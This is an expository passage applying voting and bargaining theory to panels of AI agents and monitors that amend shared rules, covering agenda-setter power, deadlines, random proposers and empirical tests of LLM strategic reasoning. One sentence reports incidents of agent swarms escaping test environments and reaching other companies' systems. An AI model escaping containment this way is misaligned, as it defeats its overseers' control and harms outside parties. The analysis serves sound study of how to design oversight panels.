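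Bernheim and colleagues prove that, for any odd number of agents from five upwards, only the last proposer's item is adopted if that agent proposes more than once or if more than M different agents propose, where M is the smallest majority. They assume that each item costs less than any M − 1 items together, and that any group of up to M agents would gain from adopting just its own items. Under similar conditions on costs, if each agent wants several items, the last proposer gets all of its own and the others get none.

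In the example, Agent 5 gains 47 minutes a day and the other four lose 13 each, so the group loses 5 minutes in total compared with having no exceptions. If all five had their exceptions, each would gain 9 minutes.

This result depends on the assumption that groups of M agents can gain from their own items. If exceptions were so burdensome that no majority could agree on a list that benefited all its members, the version without exceptions would be the Condorcet winner, and the group would adopt it as long as a majority of agents could propose. A designer could therefore keep exceptions out by making them burdensome enough for their owners.

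### Why more proposers can mean fewer winners

The last proposer gains when other agents propose first. The table shows what happens when the five agents start with no exceptions and the designer adds proposers one at a time.

| Proposers in order | Exceptions adopted |
|---|---|
| Agent 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Agent 1, Agent 5 | 1, 5 |
| Agent 3, Agent 1, Agent 5 | 5 |

When Agent 5 is the only proposer, it has to offer two other agents an exception to get their votes. If Agent 1 has a turn first, it can protect its own exception and remove Agent 2's. It does this by proposing exceptions for Agents 1, 2 and 3, which Agent 5 then replaces with exceptions for Agents 1 and 5. If Agent 1 proposed exceptions for Agents 1 and 5 directly, Agent 5 would remove Agent 1's exception in the last round.

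Agent 3 would get no exception in either of these cases, so if it has a turn before Agent 1, it wants only to reduce the costs. It proposes only Agent 5's exception, and everyone but Agent 1 votes for it. An agent that expects to get nothing thus takes the last proposer's role. The more agents can propose, the more likely it is that one of them expects to get nothing.

The voting record can be misleading in such a process. Suppose Agent 4 proposes first and Agent 5 second, and Agent 4 proposes exceptions for Agents 1, 2 and 5. Agents 1 and 2 would vote against their own exceptions because they know that if the proposal passed, Agent 5 would remove those two exceptions in the next round. If it failed, Agent 5 would propose the same list again, and Agents 1 and 2 would keep their exceptions. However, Agents 3, 4 and 5 would outvote them.

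Agent 5's power depends on choosing its proposal as each round comes. If it had to commit in advance to proposing only its own exception, the other four agents could reject that list in both rounds and end up with no exceptions. With a single setter, the lack of commitment could protect voters because it made some threats empty. Here, Agent 5 can credibly threaten to win two votes with a deal in the last round, so the agents who would lose from that deal accept Agent 5's exception.

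The last proposer also does not need many rounds. Bernheim and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the share of proposer orders in which the last proposer gets its own item and nothing else, whatever the initial default. They exclude orders in which an agent proposes twice in a row. With five agents and costs like those in the example, the bound is 30 per cent for two rounds, 95 per cent for three and almost 99 per cent for four. With 101 agents, it is above 99 per cent for three rounds, provided any two items together cost more than any single item.

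This can still happen when some agents are copies of the same model. Suppose 15 agents form five groups of three copies, and each group wants one exception. Under similar conditions on costs, only the last proposer's group gets its exception if agents from at least four groups propose, or if another copy from that group has an earlier turn. The result is less certain when the groups differ in size and the last proposer belongs to a small one. That group may then need so many votes from larger groups that the larger groups could form a majority without it and protect their own exceptions.

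### The exception for three agents

The theorem on exceptions does not cover panels of three. With three agents, M − 1 is 1, so its assumption about costs would require each exception to cost less than every other, which is impossible.

Suppose Agent 1's exception is the least burdensome and Agent 3's the most, and any two agents would gain from having both their exceptions. Agent 3 proposes last, and the default contains the exceptions of Agents 1 and 2. Agent 3 would like to replace one of these with its own, but the agent whose exception remains would refuse because Agent 3's exception is more burdensome than the one it replaces. The best Agent 3 can do is remove Agent 2's exception with Agent 1's support, which leaves only Agent 1's exception. Agents 1 and 2 both prefer this outcome to Agent 3's exception alone, so Agent 3's exception alone is no longer a Condorcet winner among the possible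 outcomes.

The table gives the result when each agent proposes once. Bernheim and colleagues use the order 1, 2, 3 as their counterexample, and the same backward reasoning gives the results for the other orders.

| Order of proposers | Exceptions adopted |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, starting from exception 1 alone or from 1 and 2 | 2, 3 |
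| 1, 2, 3, from any other start | 1 |

The last proposer still gets its exception alone in four of the six orders. The initial default affects the outcome in only one order, where Agent 1 does worse if it starts with an exception. Starting with Agent 1's exception alone leads to exceptions for Agents 2 and 3, while starting with no exceptions leads to Agent 1's exception alone. If Agent 2 or Agent 3 proposed in an extra round at the beginning, the outcome would be exceptions for Agents 2 and 3 whatever the initial default.

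Bernheim and colleagues call the three-agent case a "technical curiosity", since most groups that make collective decisions are larger. But three is a natural size for a panel of AI monitors, because it is the smallest number at which a majority can outvote a faulty member. A designer of such a panel cannot assume that the initial rule is irrelevant just because every monitor has had a turn to propose.

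The last proposer can still have an advantage in a panel of three. In the choice among W, X, Y and Z, the last monitor got its favourite in every order. If three or more agents are dividing a fixed amount of something, such as computing time, Bernheim and colleagues show that the last proposer gets at least half. In large groups it gets nearly everything, provided voters treat ties consistently.

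### Drawing the proposer at random

If the last proposer's power comes partly from everyone knowing who it will be, a designer could reduce it by drawing each proposer at random just before its turn. *Voting with Random Proposers* shows that this works well when preferences are single-peaked. In its model, everyone knows the number of rounds and the distribution of the agents' ideal outcomes, but not who will propose next.

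Suppose the agents must decide how many minutes a command may wait, from 0 to 60. Their ideals are spread evenly over this range, so the median is 30. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal. If the default is 20 when the last round begins, a majority will accept anything from 20 to 40, because each of these values is at least as close to the median as 20 is. A last proposer whose ideal is 50 will therefore move the limit to 40, while one whose ideal is 10 will leave it at 20.

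An agent with ideal 20 that proposes just before the last proposer will propose 30 rather than 20. If the group adopts 30, nobody can change the rule afterwards, and the agent's loss is exactly 100. If the group adopts 20, the last proposer may move the rule as far as 40, and the agent's expected loss is about 178. Even an agent with ideal 0 does better by proposing 30, for a certain loss of 900, than by securing a default of 0, which would let the last proposer choose any value and give an expected loss of 1,200.

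The agent moderates its proposal because it doesn't know who will propose next. If the agent with ideal 20 knew that the last proposer's ideal was 10, it could propose 20 and get exactly what it wanted. In the model with a known order, a majority of agents (51 in a group of 101) may need to propose before the group is sure to reach the Condorcet winner. When proposers are drawn at random, two rounds can be enough.

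Two rounds are always enough if the most extreme agent prefers the median to the gamble. Put the ideals on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m be the median, μ the mean and σ² the variance. If m is at least one half, the most extreme agent has its ideal at 0. The median gives it a sure loss of m². If it proposes 0 and 0 becomes the default, its expected loss is σ² + μ². It therefore chooses the median if σ² ≥ m² − μ². This condition holds when the mean and median are close, or when the ideals are widely spread. The proof also assumes that the two sides of the distribution are not too unbalanced.

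If the ideals are heavily skewed, an agent at the far end may take the risk of proposing its own ideal when the default is also at that end. The process can then fail to reach the median only if every proposer before the last round comes from that end. Fewer than half of the agents are at that end, so the chance of reaching the median in T rounds is at least 1 − (1/2)^(T−1), or about 97 per cent for six rounds.

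These results require proposers, but not voters, to look ahead. If proposers follow the strategy in the model, myopic and sophisticated voters choose the same winner in every round. Proposers must also weigh one large loss more heavily than several small ones. If losses grew only in proportion to distance, the agent with ideal 0 would be indifferent between the median and the gamble, and a slight skew could make it prefer the gamble.

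The model assumes a group so large that no agent proposes twice and no proposal reveals anything about what the others want. *Voting with Random Proposers* suggests that the result may hold approximately in large finite groups, but a panel of three is very different. The assumption of single-peaked preferences is a more serious limitation. A proposer can protect itself by proposing the median only because no later proposal beats it, and when the monitors' preferences form a cycle, no version offers that protection.

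### Giving up a vote in order to propose

Another way to limit proposers is to make them give up their vote. In *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025), each agent chooses either to propose or to vote. The procedure draws two of the proposals at random, and only the agents who chose to vote decide between them. If there is only one proposal, the group adopts it without a vote. If nobody proposes, the group adopts the ideal of a randomly drawn agent.

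Gersbach assumes that the agents know one another's ideals, which lie on a line, and that losses again grow with the square of the distance. If the number of agents is odd, there is an equilibrium in which only the median agent makes a proposal, which is its own ideal, and everyone else votes. An agent to the left of the median could also propose, but giving up its vote would leave a majority of voters to the right of the median. They would reject anything to the left of the median's proposal, and the agent has no reason to propose anything to the right of it. The median agent has no reason to stop proposing either, because the ideal of a randomly chosen agent would then take effect.

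With an even number of agents, there is an equilibrium in which the two middle agents propose and a coin toss decides between them. Other equilibria can be worse. Suppose four agents want waiting times of 6, 7, 13 and 14 minutes. In one equilibrium, the two outer agents propose 6 and 14, the two inner agents split their votes, and a coin toss decides. The agent that wants 6 has an expected loss of 32. If it voted instead of proposing, 14 would be the only proposal and its loss would be 64. To win outright, it would have to propose more than 12, for a loss of more than 36. The agent that wants 7 has an expected loss of 25, which would rise to more than 32 if it made a proposal. No agent gains by changing its choice, so the group ends up with either 6 or 14 minutes, the two extremes.

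To prevent this, Gersbach adds an artificial voter when the number of agents is even. This "AI voter" is only a program that casts an extra vote based on a randomly drawn ideal. He also replaces the single vote between two proposals with a series of knockout votes among all of them. With an odd number of voters, the proposal closest to the median voter always wins. The other proposers would do at least as well by voting instead, and Gersbach assumes that an indifferent agent votes. Only one agent therefore proposes in equilibrium, and it must be the median agent, because otherwise its neighbour could propose the median's ideal and win.

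However, the random draw can decide the outcome. In the example with four agents, the median is the agent that wants 7 if the artificial voter's ideal is below 7, and the agent that wants 13 if that ideal is above 13. If the ideal falls between 7 and 13, the artificial voter is the median, and the theorem doesn't cover that case because the artificial voter cannot propose.

Three monitors need a median but no artificial voter. When they judged versions only by strictness, Monitor 1 could propose Z alone without losing to a rival proposal. If Monitor 2 proposed X against it, Monitor 3 would be the only voter and would choose Z. If Monitor 3 proposed Y instead, Monitor 2 would choose Z. With their original preferences, any monitor that proposes alone can be beaten. If Monitor 1 proposes Z, Monitor 3 can propose Y and win Monitor 2's vote. If Monitor 3 proposes Y, Monitor 2 can propose X and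 win Monitor 1's vote. If Monitor 2 proposes X, Monitor 1 can propose Z and win Monitor 3's vote.

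## What happens when no round is known to be the last

Agents that share a rule for as long as a system runs may never know which round will be the last. Suppose a single setter again makes every proposal to the three sophisticated monitors and ranks the versions W, X, Y, Z, but the number of rounds has no limit. The monitors can still settle on a version, but which one now depends on the version they start from, and the setter no longer always gets W.

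### Reasoning without a last round

Without a known last round, sophisticated agents cannot reason backwards from a final vote. Whether Monitor 2 should vote for X depends on whether the setter would later replace X. That depends on what the monitors would accept then, which depends on what they would expect to happen after that.

When no round is known to be the last, a shared expectation about which versions would stay in force once adopted lets the monitors judge each proposal by the version it would eventually lead to. The expectation is consistent if the setter could never get a majority to replace one lasting version with another, and could always get a majority to replace a version that isn't lasting with one that is.

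Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong in 2011, and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann in 2014, studied a single setter when no round is known to be the last. Ali and colleagues compare these results with those for a limited number of rounds. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, the process ends when a proposal fails or when the setter proposes the current default. Agents care only about the version in force at the end, and they prefer any version to an endless process. In Diermeier and Fong's model, the process never ends, each version takes effect while it is the default, and the agents are very patient. This model is closer to the case of agents who must follow a rule while they are still amending it.

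Both models predict the same outcomes if there are finitely many versions and no agent is indifferent between any two. The predictions assume that agents respond only to the current default and ignore how it came about.

### The stable set

As before, one version improves on another if both the setter and a majority of voters prefer it. A set of versions is stable, in a sense that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if it meets two conditions:

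- No version in the set improves on another version in the set.
- For every version outside the set, some version in the set improves on it.

Only versions the setter ranks higher can improve on a given version, so we can find the stable set by working down the setter's ranking. We include the setter's favourite, then add each further version only if it beats every version already included. This procedure always produces exactly one stable set.

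For the monitors, we include W and leave out X, which loses to W. We include Y, which beats W, and leave out Z, which loses to Y, so the stable set is W and Y. It meets the first condition because the setter prefers W to Y while a majority prefers Y to W, so neither improves on the other. It meets the second because W improves on X and Y improves on Z.

Diermeier and Fong, and Anesi and Seidmann, proved that the possible final outcomes are exactly the versions in the stable set. If the initial default is in the set, it stays in force. Otherwise, the setter gets its favourite among the versions in the set that beat the default. The last column of the table follows from this theorem.

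| Initial default | One round | Three or more rounds | No known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| Y | X | W | Y |
| Z | Y | W | Y |

Ali and colleagues reach the same outcomes by reasoning through the four defaults one at a time:

- From W, the setter has nothing to gain from a change.
- From X, the setter proposes W. Monitors 1 and 3 know that W will stay in force, and they prefer it to X.
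- From Y, a proposal of either W or X would lead to W. Monitors 2 and 3 prefer Y to W, so they reject both.
- From Z, a proposal of W or X would again lead to W, which all three monitors like less than Z. But Monitors 2 and 3 pass Y, because they know that it will stay.

When Y is the default, the setter and two of the three monitors, Monitors 1 and 2, would prefer X, and in a single round they would adopt it. They cannot do so when no round is known to be the last, because the setter would go on to replace X with W and has no way to promise not to.

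This gives the monitors some protection, because the final version is always either the initial default or a version that beats it. By contrast, a limit of three rounds takes them from Z to W even though all three prefer Z. But having no known last round protects them only from versions that lose to the default. If they start from X, they still adopt W, although all three prefer Z, because the setter never proposes Z.

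The theorem also shows when the starting version does not affect the outcome, even if no round is known to be the last. Every version in the stable set stays in force if the process starts there, so the outcome can be the same from every start only if the set has a single member. That member must be the setter's favourite, and it must beat every other version, which makes it a Condorcet winner. In the 606 manipulable combinations of rankings where the setter's favourite is not a Condorcet winner, removing the limit on the number of proposals makes the outcome depend on the starting version.

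### Never settling and settling in different places

Myopic monitors who vote on random proposals keep changing their rule forever, though the initial default soon stops mattering. The sophisticated monitors and their setter change the rule at most once, but the initial default permanently decides whether they end up with W or Y.

A designer could tell these failures apart by running the process several times from different defaults. Repeated replacements within a single run would indicate endless change, while different final rules across runs, each apparently stable, would indicate that the outcome depends on the starting default.

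The remedies differ too. Ending the process at an arbitrary moment stops endless change, although the result depends on the moment chosen. If the group has already settled, ending the process has no effect, so the designer has to choose the initial default carefully or announce a limit beforehand, which in this example would give the setter its favourite.

Foresight explains only part of the difference, because the myopic monitors also faced random proposals. A single setter making every proposal would lead them from Z through Y and X to W and stop there, with or without a limit. Looking ahead protects the monitors against a setter when no round is known to be the last, although it did not when the setter was known to have three rounds.

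### Why a setter may want a deadline

Ali and colleagues prove a general result about the number of rounds a setter prefers. Let U_T(x₀) be the setter's payoff with T rounds and initial default x₀, and let U_∞(x₀) be its payoff with no limit. If there are finitely many versions and nobody is indifferent, then for any T′ > T ≥ 1:

U_T′(x₀) ≥ U_T(x₀) ≥ U_∞(x₀)

Removing the limit on rounds never helps the setter, although additional rounds never hurt it. In a single round, the setter can choose its favourite among all the versions that beat the default, whereas without a limit it can choose only among those that also belong to the stable set.

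By the same theorem, either the limit makes no difference to the setter's payoff from any starting point, or there is some starting point from which the setter does best with two or more rounds, less well with one, and worst with no limit. The monitors' problem is an example of the second case. Starting from Y, the setter gets W with two or more rounds, X with one, and only Y with no limit.

A setter may therefore gain by creating a deadline where none exists. Ali and colleagues suggest that the setter could declare a crisis, or tie the proposal to another matter that has a deadline, such as raising the government's debt ceiling. In a group of AI agents, a setter that also controls the schedule could announce that voting will close after three more rounds. When voting starts from Y or Z, Monitors 2 and 3 would oppose this deadline if they had a say, because it would lead to W instead of Y.

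The deadline helps the setter only if everyone believes it. It makes the last proposal a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the setter cannot amend later even if it wants to. If the setter could reopen the vote afterwards, sophisticated monitors would ignore the announced deadline.

### A fixed chance of stopping

A process with no fixed limit may still be likely to end soon. Suppose that it continues after each round with probability β. If β is 0, there is only one round. Ali and colleagues interpret the model without a limit as the case in which β is close to 1.

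For values of β in between, we need to know how strongly the monitors prefer one version to another, because the result of voting for a proposal is now uncertain. Suppose Y is the default, and Monitor 2's payoffs are 3 for X, 2 for Y, 1 for Z and 0 for W. The setter proposes X. Monitor 1 votes for it, since it prefers both X and W to Y, and Monitor 3 votes against, so Monitor 2 decides. If X passes, it becomes final with probability 1 − β, and otherwise the setter replaces it with W. Voting for X is therefore worth 3(1 − β) to Monitor 2, and keeping Y is worth 2, so Monitor 2 votes for X only if β is less than one third. This means the setter can move the monitors away from Y only if the process lasts fewer than one and a half rounds on average.

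In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, an early version of their 2011 paper, Diermeier and Fong (2008) apply the same stopping rule to a group dividing money. In their simplest example, a setter and two voters divide six dollars. The setter votes too, so it needs only one other vote. The initial default gives the setter one dollar, Voter A two and Voter B three.

In a single round, the setter would take four dollars, leave Voter A with two and give Voter B nothing. Voter A would accept because it loses nothing. But if the process is likely to continue, Voter A rejects the same offer, because Voter B, with nothing to lose, would let the setter take all six dollars in the next round. Voter A would keep its two dollars only if the process stopped immediately, so accepting is worth 2(1 − β) dollars on average. Voter A therefore insists that Voter B also get at least two dollars, and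 each of the three ends up with two.

Voter A protects Voter B only out of self-interest. If it were known in advance that there would be exactly two rounds, this protection would fail and the setter would get all six dollars. Voter B would get nothing in the last round in any case, so it would have no reason to resist in the first.

Larger groups behave similarly. In one example, a setter and four voters divide ten dollars, and the setter needs two votes besides its own. In a single round, it could keep seven dollars. With a high chance of further rounds, it may have to give two dollars each to three voters and keep only four. The setter pays three voters, although two votes would be enough, because this leaves it no cheap way to replace any of them.

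But the model allows more than one outcome. From the same default, the setter could also get one dollar and three voters three dollars each, if everyone expects that outcome. Diermeier and Fong also find equilibria in which the setter chooses its proposals partly at random and, if the process lasts at least two rounds, takes everything. These equilibria disappear if the group must first vote on whether to discuss a new proposal. A high chance of further rounds therefore allows voters to protect one another but does not guarantee that they will.

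### When agents learn about the end

Agents that do not know at first when the process will end may find out before it does. Ali and colleagues show that, with enough notice, the setter has as much power as under a limit announced at the beginning. Three rounds' notice lets the setter get W from whatever version the monitors have in force at the time. Under simple majority rule, three rounds' notice is also enough in any distribution problem. Because the number of remaining rounds matters rather than the time, half a minute's notice is enough if a round takes ten seconds.

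The same question arises when several agents propose. In the earlier example, five coding agents each wanted an exception to a shared rule, and the last proposer usually got its own exception and nothing else. Bernheim and colleagues extend this result to processes in which chance determines the number of rounds and the proposers. For example, the process may stop with the same probability after each round, so there is no maximum number of rounds, and each agent may be equally likely to propose next.

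In this extension, the last proposer's power depends on how early the others learn how many rounds remain and who will propose in each. Suppose everyone learns this just before the last two rounds. If every agent is equally likely to be the second-to-last proposer, the probability that the five coding agents adopt only the last proposer's exception is at least 40 per cent. This outcome is certain if the same agent proposes in both rounds, or if the second-to-last proposer has the most burdensome exception of the other four agents. The probability that they adopt either the last proposer's exception alone or the exceptions of the last two proposers is at least 80 per cent. With more notice, the probability that they adopt only the last proposer's exception rises towards 100 per cent.

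The agents need even less information if the process ends with a round of final proposals. Suppose at least three agents each get one last turn, and the software draws the next proposer at random from those still waiting. Everyone knows that this phase has begun, but they learn who will go last only when two agents remain. Bernheim and colleagues prove that with N agents, the probability that the group adopts only the last proposer's exception is at least (N − 2)/N, which is 60 per cent for five agents and 98 per cent for 101. A designer who adds this round to be fair may therefore give one agent nearly all the power.

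These results require the same conditions as the earlier theorem on exceptions, and also that a list with more exceptions always costs more than one with fewer. They do not cover a process that can stop at any moment without warning.

### Agents that remember earlier versions

The stable-set result assumes that agents ignore how the current default came about. *One-deviation principle and dynamic voting* (Vartiainen, 2012) drops this assumption and also removes the setter. Any majority can replace the default with any version, and the process ends when no majority wants another change. The agents follow a plan that specifies, for every possible sequence of past defaults, whether to stop or which version to adopt next. The plan must always end, and no majority may ever be able to reach a final version it prefers by departing from the plan once.

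Vartiainen proves that a set of versions can be the possible outcomes of such a plan exactly when it is what he calls a consistent choice set. For any version x in the set and any version y that a majority might adopt in its place, the set must contain a version z that does not beat x and is either y itself or a version that beats y. This means the group always has an acceptable way to move on from y that leaves no majority better off than it was with x.

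One of his examples has the same majority relation as the monitors' problem. The only consistent choice set consists of X, Y and Z. The table gives a plan that supports all three.

| Version the monitors intend to keep | Version that beats it | What they do if someone gets that version adopted |
|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Replace Z with Y |
| Y | X | Replace X with Z |
| Z | Y | Replace Y with X |

Suppose the monitors intend to keep X. Monitors 1 and 3 prefer Z, but if they adopted it, Monitors 2 and 3 would replace it with Y. The monitors would then intend to keep Y, because the consequences shown in the second row of the table would deter them from bringing back X. Monitor 1 would end up with its least favourite version, so it does not vote for Z.

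How the monitors respond to a default therefore depends on its history. They leave Z in place if they intended to keep it, but replace it if it has just displaced X. The cycle that kept myopic monitors changing the rule helps these monitors settle on one, because it provides a punishment for every departure.

No such plan can support W. A majority could replace W with Z, and from there the process could end only at Z or at Y, the one version that beats Z. A majority prefers either to W, so nothing would deter the change. With a setter, W could survive because nobody else could propose Z.

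Vartiainen shows that without memory and with no ties, a plan of this kind exists only if there is a Condorcet winner. Memory is unnecessary when a single setter makes all the proposals. The setter proposes only changes that it likes, so each change moves the default up the setter's ranking and the process cannot return to an earlier version.

Vartiainen's model shows that farsighted agents can always settle, even without a setter or a deadline, but it does not show that they will. He considers only plans that come to an end, and the agents must all follow the same one. The model also does not predict whether the monitors will settle on X, Y or Z. The monitors need to know only the sequence of past defaults, not who voted for each change, so a shared log of earlier versions would be enough, even with secret ballots.

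## Whether AI agents meet the assumptions

The theorems about a limited number of rounds give conditions under which the final version doesn't depend on the initial default, a property called start-independence. They assume that the limit is real, that everyone knows which round is the last, and that the agents reason backward from it. They also assume that the agents' preferences and the list of voters stay fixed. Economists chose these assumptions with legislators in mind. Language-model agents meet some of them more easily than people do and others less easily, and some violations matter much more than others.

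### A limit that binds

Ali and colleagues justify the limit by citing a deadline and an "inherent constraint on the speed" at which a legislature can consider proposals. If τ is the time left until the decision takes effect and Δ is the shortest time a round can take, there can be at most τ/Δ rounds, rounded down. In a year, a committee that needs a week for each amendment can hold 52 rounds, while three monitors that need ten seconds could hold about three million.

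The theorem applies to three million rounds as well as to 52, but agents are unlikely to reason back from a vote three million rounds away. Until the deadline was close, they would probably behave as if there were no known last round. The time each vote takes therefore provides little protection with AI agents, so the limit has to come from a deadline or from a cap that the software enforces.

A budget takes effect on a set date, but a rule for holding commands applies until someone changes it. Ali and colleagues would treat such a rule as a series of separate decisions, one for each future date. The monitors' rule for Tuesday, for example, could close to amendments at midnight on Monday. This works if preferences about Tuesday's rule don't depend on Monday's rule, which is doubtful if agents have to reorganise their work after every change.

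Running many agents at once does not add rounds, because under the amendment procedure each round needs the result of the one before.

A cap on the number of proposals works only if everyone believes it will hold, so the agents must be unable to lift it. This is easy to ensure in a laboratory game but may be harder elsewhere. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions incidents in which swarms of agents escaped their test environments and gained access to other companies' systems.

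### Knowing which round is the last

The last round must be common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows which round is the last, knows that the others know, and so on. When several agents propose, the same applies to the order of proposers. This is easier to arrange in software than in a parliament, because all agents can be given the same notice and told that it is the same. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) showed agents the current round and the maximum number of rounds before each vote. But the game ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, so the agents could not know in advance which round would be the last.

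One agent's mistake can change the result. Suppose Y is the default, one round is left, and the setter proposes X. Monitors 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so X should pass. But if Monitor 2 wrongly believes that another round will follow, it expects the setter to replace X with W in that round if X passes now, and expects to get X in that round if it votes no now. It therefore votes no, and the group is left with Y.

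An agent may also know the limit on proposals from its instructions and still ignore it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played repeated games in which they could cooperate or defect, and knew the chance that the game would end after each round. When that chance was 75 per cent, a Gemini model mentioned the game's likely length in 98.6 per cent of its 148 explanations, and an OpenAI model mentioned it in three of its ten. In one of those three, the OpenAI model noted the 75 per cent chance and then chose to cooperate to build trust for later rounds. Ten explanations are too few to compare the two models reliably.

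### Reasoning back from the last round

The usual test of backward reasoning is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the last of ten rounds, a player that cares only about its own score should defect, because nobody can punish it afterwards. If both will defect in round ten, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same argument applies back to round one.

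*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round one, more than 54 per cent of the time in every round up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first, and cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round ten. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round.

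Gemini's sudden change shows that it used the information about the last round. But defecting in the last round only requires knowing that no rounds follow, not looking ahead. Evidence of backward reasoning would have to come from earlier rounds, and even there cooperation doesn't rule it out, because cooperating can be a shrewd way to exploit an opponent that returns favours. Claude's cooperation is also hard to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it fails to apply backward reasoning to such choices.

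*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a smaller study of older models, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Groups of four played ten rounds, and in each round every agent divided 20 tokens between itself and a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so a contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one it gave. People usually contribute less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not give less when Teo pointed out the last round. They seem to have responded to the general description of the game without working out what the current round implied.

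Other tests suggest that models have trouble with long chains of reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used models' written reasoning to measure how far ahead they looked in a board game. They looked an average of 1.78 moves ahead, compared with four to six for people playing the same game. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' beliefs about their opponents became less accurate as the number of reasoning steps grew, and more accurate beliefs did not reliably lead to better moves. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) also found that performance fell as games with formal rules grew longer, although three of the models tested did well in most settings.

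*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found contrary evidence when it tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in games that required up to ten levels of reasoning about an opponent. The models usually reasoned to about the right depth when the instructions described how the opponent reasoned. In some games they did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's reasoning from its past moves. A voter in the amendment procedure must likewise infer how the others rank the versions and how far ahead they look, unless someone tells it.

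None of these tests involves voting. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does. A model receives its own ranking, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, and a program checks whether any other ballot would have given it a better result. No results for language models have been published, and the design covers only single elections. Nobody has tested whether an agent would vote as Monitor 1 does, to replace its favourite version with its least favourite because of what will follow.

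### When some voters look further ahead than others

With a single setter, limited foresight does not matter if all the voters share the same limit. Suppose every monitor looks d rounds beyond the current one and the setter always proposes φ(p), its favourite improvement on the default p. The monitors then compare φᵈ⁺¹(p), the version they expect if the proposal passes, with φᵈ(p), the version they expect if it fails. By the definition of φ, a majority prefers the first unless the two are the same. With at least three rounds, the setter therefore still gets W from every start, whatever d is.

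Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when voters are only partly sophisticated, but they suspect it matters whether some look further ahead than others. It can matter in the monitors' problem. Suppose Monitors 1 and 3 are myopic, while Monitor 2 and the setter look ahead and know that the other two do not.

| Initial default | All monitors look equally far ahead | Only Monitor 2 looks ahead |
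|---|---|---|
| W | W | W |
| X | W | W |
| Y | W | X |
| Z | W | X |

The table holds for three or more rounds. To get from Y to W, the setter must first replace Y with X or W. Monitor 1 would vote for either and Monitor 3 for neither, so Monitor 2 decides. It ranks X first but foresees that the setter would then replace X with W, so it blocks both until the last round, when it votes for X because X can no longer be replaced. From Z, Monitors 1 and 3 reject both W and X, so the setter has to go through Y, where Monitor 2 blocks W and X in the same way. One farsighted voter among myopic ones is therefore enough to make the outcome depend on the starting version again.

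Limited foresight can also make the outcome depend on the default again when the monitors take turns to propose. If they propose in the order 1, 2, 3 and look ahead, they end with Y from every default. If they are instead myopic both as voters and as proposers, they still reach Y from W, X or Z. But if they start from Y, Monitor 1 replaces it with X, Monitor 2 keeps X, and Monitor 3 replaces X with Z. The group then ends with Z instead of Y, Monitor 3's favourite, only because it started with Y.

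### Preferences that hold still

The theorems assume that each agent has one strict ranking, which stays the same in every round. A single model that chooses inconsistently, as in the studies of AI judges, violates this assumption. In groups, other influences can also change an agent's choices.

The wording of the instructions can affect whether AI agents reach agreement. Berdoz and colleagues warned some groups that malicious agents might be present and gave others no warning, although none of the groups contained any. Among groups running on Qwen3-14B, 75.4 per cent reached a valid agreement without the warning, compared with 59.1 per cent with it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite research showing that language models' votes depend on the voting method, the order of the options, the persona the model adopts and the amount of randomness in its output.

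Letting models reason before they act can matter even more. In one of Rehm's fishery games, agents passed 23.6 per cent of valid proposals in the baseline runs and 62.0 per cent with reasoning switched on. Better drafting may explain part of the increase, since the proposed laws differed between the two sets of runs. But the rate rose for every type of law. For catch limits, it rose from 32.9 to 86.5 per cent.

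Discussion can also change what agents prefer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, asked three small models from different companies to rate 100 machine-learning papers from 1 to 10. The models then discussed each paper for up to ten rounds and rated it again in private. The instructions allowed them to keep their first rating, adopt the agreed one or choose another. For 82 of the 100 papers, the later ratings matched the agreed rating exactly.

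In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), agents often failed to follow even preferences that the researchers had spelled out. Three agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, divided three kinds of goods, and each had a formula for how much it valued them. Under majority voting, only 24 per cent of proposals would have left the proposing agent better off than the current division. A prediction of the outcome based on those formulas would therefore have used the wrong preferences.

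Random voting mistakes do little to stop the setter if it has enough rounds to repeat failed proposals. Suppose three myopic monitors each vote against their own preference one time in ten, independently. A proposal that two of the three prefer then passes 82.8 per cent of the time. Starting from Z, the setter has a 57 per cent chance of passing Y, X and W in turn, each at the first attempt. With six rounds, it can repeat failed proposals and gets W 99 per cent of the time.

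A lasting change in one monitor's ranking is more serious. In the earlier example, the setter can no longer move the group from X to W if Monitor 1 swaps the two middle versions in its ranking. A persuasive message could cause that swap. It would prevent the move to W if it arrived while X was still the default, but would have no effect once W had replaced X.

The ranking must also be strict, or the agents must at least treat ties consistently. Agents may well have no preference between two drafts that differ by a few words, so a designer could tell them to keep the default whenever they are indifferent.

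### Who counts as a voter

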